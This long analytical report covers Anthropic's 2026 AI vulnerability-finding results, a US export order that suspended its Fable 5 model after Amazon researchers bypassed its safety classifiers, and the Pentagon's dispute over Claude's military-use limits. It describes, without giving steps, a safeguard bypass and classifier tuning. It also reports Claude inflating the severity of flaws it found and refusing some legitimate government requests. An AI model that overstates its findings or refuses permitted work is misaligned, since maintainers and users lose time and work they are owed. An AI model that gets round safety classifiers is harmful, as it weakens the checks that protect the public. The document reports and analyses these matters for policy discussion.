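Mythos Preview found many security flaws in early use. HotHardware reports that Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems with the model, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as a similar scan with an older Claude model had found in version 148. In wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections, the model found a flaw that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The maintainers have since fixed it.

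In October Anthropic said that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports over 9,300 patches so far, or about 7% of the total.

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thought the true number of vulnerabilities was at least five times higher, because the figures came from a survey of only some partners. The survey produced 33 reports and Glasswing had about 200 members, so multiplying the figures by six would assume that members who didn't respond found as much as those who did. They may well have found less, since organisations with good results have more reason to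 report them. Outsiders also can't check the figure of 129,000, because companies usually repair their own software without publishing every flaw.

### VulnCheck's count of fixes

Anthropic's work on open-source software is easier to check, because the company publishes a dashboard and a ledger of the flaws that its models find there. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, analysed both in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). On 2 November Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings, of which the ledger marked 217 (0.57%) as fixed. Another 419 were marked "withdrawn", and more than 1,600 were duplicates. VulnCheck called this "a staggering failure".

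The percentage is correct, but the two numbers used to calculate it aren't comparable. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the 37,966 as every separate crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone had checked it. Maintainers of open-source projects can't be expected to fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, and Anthropic (2026) says it had reported 5,087.

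The number of fixes is also disputable. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard, which counted 629 findings as patched because the maintainers had released a repair. VulnCheck had used only the 217 with the status "fixed" in the ledger. The choice of figures changes the result by a factor of more than 20:

| | Share of all 37,966 findings | Share of the 5,087 reported |
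|---|---|---|
| 217 marked as fixed in the ledger | 0.57% | 4.3% |
| 629 patched, according to the dashboard | 1.7% | 12.4% |

VulnCheck's most alarming claim was that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Over the same two months, however, the number of patched findings on the dashboard rose by 208, from the 421 that VulnCheck's own researcher noted in September (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629 in November. The ledger seems to lag behind the repairs, which is a fault in Anthropic's record-keeping and a reason not to judge the whole project by the ledger.

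Even 12.4% is low. Maintainers had not yet patched about seven in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, though some reports were only days old and others may have been wrong.

VulnCheck also counted 442 entries that credited Anthropic in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck takes the low number of exploited flaws as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers. It could equally be low because maintainers repaired the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the project. The count fits both explanations, and it leaves out any flaws that partners fixed in their own products.

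### Human review as the bottleneck

Anthropic says progress is slow because it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" the model's findings (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). It pays six outside security firms to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 94.2% of them.

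The dashboard supports this but also points to delays after the review. Of the 6,009 findings the firms had confirmed, only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report the rest, some of which will be duplicates. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then need time to write a fix.

In October Anthropic tried to get around the shortage of reviewers by offering a scanner that maintainers can request for their own projects. This speeds up reporting, but maintainers, who were already overloaded, receive unchecked results and have to sort through them themselves. HotHardware had reported months earlier that some maintainers were asking Anthropic to slow down.

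Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool built into a huge number of devices, reported that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, with nine still to assess. About three-quarters of the reports he had assessed were therefore wrong, compared with 6% in the outside firms' reviews. Curl is only one project, and experts have searched its code for years, which leaves fewer real flaws to find. The firms and the maintainers also used different standards, because Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed if the bug is real, even when somebody has already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it.

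Claude also tends to exaggerate how serious flaws are. In September, Garrity calculated from the ledger that Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings as high or critical, while maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. Overrated reports take maintainers' attention away from more urgent work.

More checking before each report would help. Cornelißen, who runs a small AI-assisted search for vulnerabilities, says that his team verifies every finding before reporting it and that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 it has reported. He has a service to promote, and a method that works for 120 flaws may be impractical for 38,000. But the fix rate is still some evidence that maintainers respond well to a manageable number of reliable reports.

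The delays matter because the head start was temporary. Anthropic's forecast in June implied that other companies would have models as strong as Mythos Preview between December 2026 and June 2027. Some of the flaws on Anthropic's list can be found without such a model, since maintainers had already repaired 18 of them before Anthropic contacted them. An attacker could have found those flaws too, and could find the thousands still waiting to be reviewed, reported or repaired.

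## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

For nearly three weeks in June 2026, the US government decided who could use Anthropic's strongest models. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and given vetted security teams Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the US, including Anthropic's employees. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company switched off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its older models stayed available.

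Commerce began easing the controls on 26 June, when a second letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's foreign staff could also use it again. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but the government knew who would be using it. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

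### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The first letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Lawfare, these letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Just Security reports that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the Anthropic case the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

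Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Lutnick had cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Yet the letter covered people from every country except the US. It also did not explain what the models would do for foreign military intelligence, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

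The legal theory is weakest on what counts as an export. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets only an answer, not the model's parameters or source code. BIS, the Commerce Department's export agency, advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS didn't already have that power.

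Commerce could argue that the risk of distillation makes access to a model equivalent to releasing it. The Harvard essay finds little support for that in the rules, which exclude object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer from a model might instead count as controlled technology if someone needed it to develop a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such item.

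Lawfare still considered the legal framework "facially plausible", and no court appears to have ruled on it. Legion, an American litigation software company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, according to Mayer Brown and The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, so a judge probably had little left to block. In November BIS regulated remote access to chips, also on an uncertain legal basis.

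### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It already blocked access from some countries, but a user's location is a poor guide to nationality. An Indian engineer on a temporary visa in California is a foreign national, and an American tourist in Paris is not.

Business customers made the problem harder. A company's software may send requests from thousands of employees through one account, and Anthropic can't see who typed each question. Greenberg Traurig points out that foreign staff could also reach the model indirectly, through sales software or an automated agent that passed their data to it. Under the letter, answering any of these foreign staff without a licence would have been a violation. Given 90 minutes, Anthropic had little choice but to shut the models down.

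Commerce had milder options. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because of the effect on American business. With such an exemption, Anthropic could have kept serving people in the US and blocked connections from abroad. Commerce could also have limited the order to the countries in the rule it cited, and Anthropic already refused customers in China and Russia. Either option would have been easier to evade than a shutdown, because foreign users could have disguised their location, but most of the people who lost access would have kept it.

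### Anthropic's tests and the government's assessment

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers that described a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in its tests, weaker models could find the same software flaws that the report described Fable 5 finding. It named its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that is right, the order did little to keep this ability from foreigners.

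Anthropic also argued that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous. It sets Fable 5's safety classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It said the Amazon technique had only got through requests in this probably harmless group. Anthropic also said nobody had found a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, despite thousands of hours of testing by the US government, the UK's AISI and others.

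One reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that the gap in its safeguards was trivial is that the company was testing its own product while it was losing sales. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives a weaker reason, which is that Anthropic can't comfortably present its model as uniquely dangerous and then call the gap trivial. Those claims are compatible, because the first is about the model without safeguards and the second is about what one technique got past them.

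Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave the government's account at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny a *Wall Street Journal* story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that this kind of work was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

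According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic has reported this opinion. The opinion doesn't necessarily contradict Kessler, since strong safeguards can have a serious gap and CAISI may have run some of its tests after the order. But it makes the missing assessment more important, because the government's specialists reportedly supplied the evidence for both sides.

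The closest thing to an independent check came from Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for the AI security company Corridor. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the order had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). His opinion is informed, but it isn't a repeat of the tests, and no outsider appears to have published a comparison of Fable 5 with the weaker models on the same task.

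Amazon was Anthropic's investor, cloud partner and competitor. A shutdown could help it as a competitor but hurt it as an investor and cloud partner, so its researchers' or executives' motives can't be reliably inferred from these interests. A supplier would also want any security-minded partner to report a weakness.

### What Anthropic gave and gained

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

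That is a strange remedy if Anthropic's tests are right, since Opus 4.8 is among the models Anthropic says could find the same flaws. The new classifier would then make customers' work harder without keeping much from an attacker. It would be more useful if Anthropic had underestimated what the technique could unlock, or if attackers could have developed it into something broader.

The company also made commitments to the government:

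- officials get early access to major new models and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's engineers on hand to help test them
- Anthropic reports significant bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, and shares its intelligence on attackers before publishing it
- it provides staff and computing power for joint research
- it helps to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. The government has not said that lifting the controls depended on any of it, but Anthropic was negotiating from a weak position while its best products were offline, so what it offered may not have been fully voluntary.

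In return, Anthropic could sell its models again, and it gained a part in writing the standards officials may use to judge the next bypass. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale that scores a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. A shared scale would help governments, which have no agreed threshold for acting. It would also protect Anthropic from another shutdown over a finding it considers minor, so officials should probably not leave the scoring to the companies that make the models.

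### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

OpenAI faced a similar restriction without receiving such a letter. On 26 June, the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and said that at the government's request it would supply the model only to customers the administration had approved. There were about 20 at first, and OpenAI did not name them. It said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold.

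OpenAI objected to making government approval of customers permanent, and described the arrangement as a short-term step towards wider release within weeks. Like Anthropic, it had a commercial reason to want more customers. Its objection is still notable, because a list of approved customers could have suited OpenAI if the government had applied it only to Anthropic.

The request suggests that the government was not simply singling out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. But it treated the two companies differently. OpenAI could plan a limited launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using. GPT-5.5 also stayed on sale, although Anthropic said that model could do what had worried officials about Fable 5.

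*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that by July Anthropic and OpenAI also needed government approval for the partners they admitted to their vetting programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disputed this.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had signed an order on this subject ten days before the letter to Anthropic. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft he rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

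The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners.

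The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Commerce then imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a different law. This did not breach the wording of the order, but it made the assurance worth much less to developers. They could not have enforced the assurance anyway, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

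Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, so it did not yet exist when Commerce sent its letter. At the July hearing, the Democratic congressman Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Developers can decline the review, but they know that a US order took Anthropic's model offline.

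### The rules in December 2026

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised the testing framework at the start of August. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord on safety controls. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

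| Measure | What it asks of developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | get a licence before foreign nationals use a named model | binding at once on the company that receives it |
| Testing framework under the June order | give officials access up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | voluntary |
| White House accord | internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | voluntary |
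| California's frontier AI law | publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | binding on large developers since January 2026 |

On 3 December the companies that signed the accord agreed with officials to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Several bills in Congress would make testing and audits compulsory, but none had become law by late November, Tam noted in *United States*.

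The threat of another letter remained. Trump had set up an AI task force in October, and one of its members, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, vowed to use export controls against companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Lack of cooperation is a much vaguer ground for a licence requirement than a security flaw, and it need not involve any danger.

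### Acting fast and acting without rules

The security case rests on how little the government could know on 12 June. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview had already shown how well such models could carry out cyberattacks, and Anthropic had warned officials about them. Sacks said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". If a bypass might unlock those abilities, waiting for a full investigation could have given attackers time to do irreversible harm, while Anthropic could restore suspended models later. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents a fast, broad suspension as the cautious choice on this view, leaving the technical argument for later.

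This is a good argument for a short pause, but a weaker one for basing the order on nationality. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, while the ban, as worded, applied to the British government researchers who had helped test the safeguards. Commerce probably chose nationality because export law was the power it had. The case for acting before the facts were clear also weakened the longer the models stayed offline.

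Members of both parties criticised the process. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter to Anthropic, and said the law did not require such a review. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation did not mean more national security.

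The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the broadest objection. It says the government can remove a model from the market without publishing criteria, setting a threshold of danger, giving reasons or allowing an appeal, and that a president could use this power to punish a company whose model he considered "too woke". There is no evidence that Fable 5 was taken offline for that reason. Legion sued within two weeks, so Cato overstates its case when it says a company cannot turn to the courts. But a judge will struggle to decide whether an order was reasonable if the government has not given its reasons.

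Commerce has good reason to keep the details of a bypass secret, but not its criteria for acting on one. It could say how severe a bypass must be to justify a suspension, how long a suspension may last before a review and who would hear an appeal, without revealing how to get past anyone's safeguards. Publishing these criteria would also help foreign customers. Mishcon de Reya points out that British companies lost a tool they relied on within hours, because of a decision that neither they nor their government could influence.

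Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and has since drafted a law that would let it do so. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only Commerce could act under the draft, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Commerce would probably have failed that test in June if Anthropic's account of the bypass is correct. The high threshold suits developers, and Congress might well choose a lower one. American courts can grant emergency orders within a day, however, so going to a judge need not take long.

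## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon's response

Three months before the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline, Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on using Claude for anything the law allows. When Anthropic refused, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated it a "supply chain risk", a label the government had typically applied to American adversaries such as China.

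### The two refused uses

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Much of what is known about the terms comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection. But it had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". That phrase comes from Anthropic's evidence to the court, and it does not specify how many people an agency must watch before the surveillance counts as "mass".

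Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake, so a better model might remove the objection. On surveillance, Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", a problem that a better model would make worse.

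The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing it, its contractors and their subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. According to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, the Pentagon argued that the two restrictions were unnecessary because legislation or military policy already covered them.

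### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

Until then the relationship had gone well. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept the new clause so that the department could add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research, began exchanging draft wording in December.

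On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 pm on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Scientific American reported that a senior official had already told Axios the government would make Anthropic "pay a price".

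Amodei publicly refused in a statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said the two uses had never been part of Anthropic's contracts.

The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, noted that neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's cited any legal authority.

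The written reasons came afterwards, in a four-page memo that Michael completed on 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations and their effect on contractors

Hegseth used two laws, each with its own route to court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, as Mayer Brown (2026) explained.

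| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | any person may deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of covered technology |
| Court | federal district court in San Francisco | federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
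| Next step | the ruling was still in force in late September | Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Hegseth's post went much further than section 3252, which only lets the secretary exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems. Taken literally, the post would have stopped a company that makes aircraft parts for the military from using Claude in its payroll department. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the ban into contractors' agreements.

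The damage spread beyond defence. One company with a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Trade associations told the court that their members didn't know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude.

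The September ruling lets the Pentagon stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them in August. Her first ground was that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael said in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon had praised Claude and never called Anthropic a risk.

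Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, and that section 3252 did not cover its conduct. The law requires the secretary to find that no milder measure is reasonably available. Hegseth asserted this in his letter, but the district court found nothing in the record about which milder measures he had considered. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

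Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. To change the model, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon would test before using. The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly build its own moral judgements into a future version.

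This argument has some merit, since testing can't prove that a model will never refuse a rare but important request. But that is true of every supplier's models. Anthropic's open objection gives it a possible motive to build in such a refusal, though a company secretly planning to do so would have had little reason to argue for months over contract wording.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential, refusing on 8 April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war.

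In September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. They also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing the department's terms, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

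Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two rulings are compatible on what the laws mean, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. They are harder to reconcile on retaliation, because both courts considered much the same events. Lin's explanation fits Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, which went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems. The refused contract terms more plausibly explain the narrower ban that the D.C. Circuit reviewed.

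On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, including by the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's objection that the majority's reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor". That is probably exaggerated, since the Pentagon must still show a risk to national security. But the majority took "manipulate" to include "arrange, operate, or control", and most software companies control how their products work.

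On 18 November, the government opposed the request for a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

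### One surveillance request under three kinds of limit

The dispute involves limits written into a contract, built into the model and set by existing law. Suppose a military analyst has phone-location records, bought from a data broker, for all two million residents of an American city. The analyst asks Claude to combine them with public social media posts and list everyone who attended a protest, and the Pentagon's lawyers consider this lawful.

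| Limit | What happens to the request | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| existing law only | Claude may produce the list | the law may have gaps, and the Pentagon's own lawyers interpret it first |
| Anthropic's contract | the analyst is forbidden to ask, but Claude may still answer | Anthropic cannot see the request |
| the model's training | Claude may refuse, whatever the contract allows | the analyst may split the task into harmless-looking steps |

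If the analyst instead had a warrant to track 20 named suspects, the law would allow it, and the contract probably would too, because tracking so few people is hardly mass surveillance. But a model trained to be wary of tracking people might still refuse. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude similarly refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

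The two courts emphasised different limits. Lin found that the military usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce technically. Claude Gov, the version of Claude made for national security work, scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the system can't block anything. Katsas emphasised Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests but has not built these two contractual bans into the software. PJ Media reports that the appeal record described Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments and classified documents.

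The Pentagon's worry about unexpected refusals is therefore partly justified, but deleting the two bans from its contract would not have changed how Claude had been trained. The department could have asked for tests on a list of essential tasks and a right to cancel the contract if Claude failed them. That would have addressed reliability more directly than a promise about lawful uses.

### The terms that competitors accepted

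OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demand, according to Canadian Lawyer. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Hegseth's break with Anthropic. Google's Gemini had been the first model on GenAI.mil, before Hegseth's January order, but that order would also require any later Google contract for AI services to allow any lawful use. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He said this while bargaining, so it is weak evidence of what the others had asked for in private.

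OpenAI had reportedly also agreed a "safety layer" with the Pentagon. Amodei called it "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff, when OpenAI had just won business that Anthropic was losing. Anthropic later published his apology for the message.

A technical layer could in principle protect people better than Anthropic's contract clause, since software can block a request that a contract can only forbid. But if OpenAI has promised to allow every lawful use, it can't block a lawful request without breaking that promise.

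Anthropic's refusal did little to prevent either use, because the Pentagon can still build the same system with a model from a competitor willing to supply it. The refusal did keep Claude out of both uses, which matters if Claude would have made more mistakes than people realised, and it brought AI surveillance to public attention.

### What the refusal cost

The agreement was a small part of Anthropic's business. At its full value, it would have brought in $100 million a year, about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue for the second quarter of 2026. Government contracts account for less than 1% of annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

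The designation threatened far more revenue than the agreement was worth. Anthropic told the court that, if the full measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and that its 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the value of the agreement. Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was trying to prove harm. Lin's injunction limited the loss, but in October Anthropic still warned investors in its prospectus of possible "material revenue losses".

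Any gains are harder to measure. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies supported Anthropic in Lin's court, and staff of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit. Their support suggests the refusal may have helped Anthropic recruit and keep engineers, but it doesn't show how many. Customers who prefer a cautious supplier may also have chosen Anthropic. Its revenue grew quickly in 2026 for many reasons, and no published figure appears to isolate the dispute's effect.

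Giving in would also have damaged Anthropic's credibility with staff and customers, because it markets itself as a careful company. It told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business.

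Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of conviction than most of its other conditions, though accepting harm to its business doesn't prove it was sincere. Amodei refused two days after Hegseth told the company what he would do, and Anthropic's competitors benefited immediately. A non-compete clause, by contrast, protects the supplier from those competitors.

### Who should decide

The argument for the Pentagon starts with democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can investigate or stop funding a military programme, but neither can remove Anthropic's management. If the few companies that make frontier models all set their own limits, together they could end up deciding military policy without being elected. Anthropic's supporters might also dislike another supplier's limits, such as a refusal to let the military use its model to defend a particular ally.

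Commanders also need to know in advance that a tool will work. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic says it has never sought a role in operational decisions, but a commander under attack could hardly wait for a company to approve an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

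The strongest case for Anthropic starts with the principle that a seller may decline work. Anthropic offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the Pentagon had others to choose from. Anthropic also knew things about Claude that its customer might not. Amodei told Michael that the company based the proposed limits on its understanding of how its models fail and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. A supplier that thinks its product is unfit for a use should say so, even if that use is legal.

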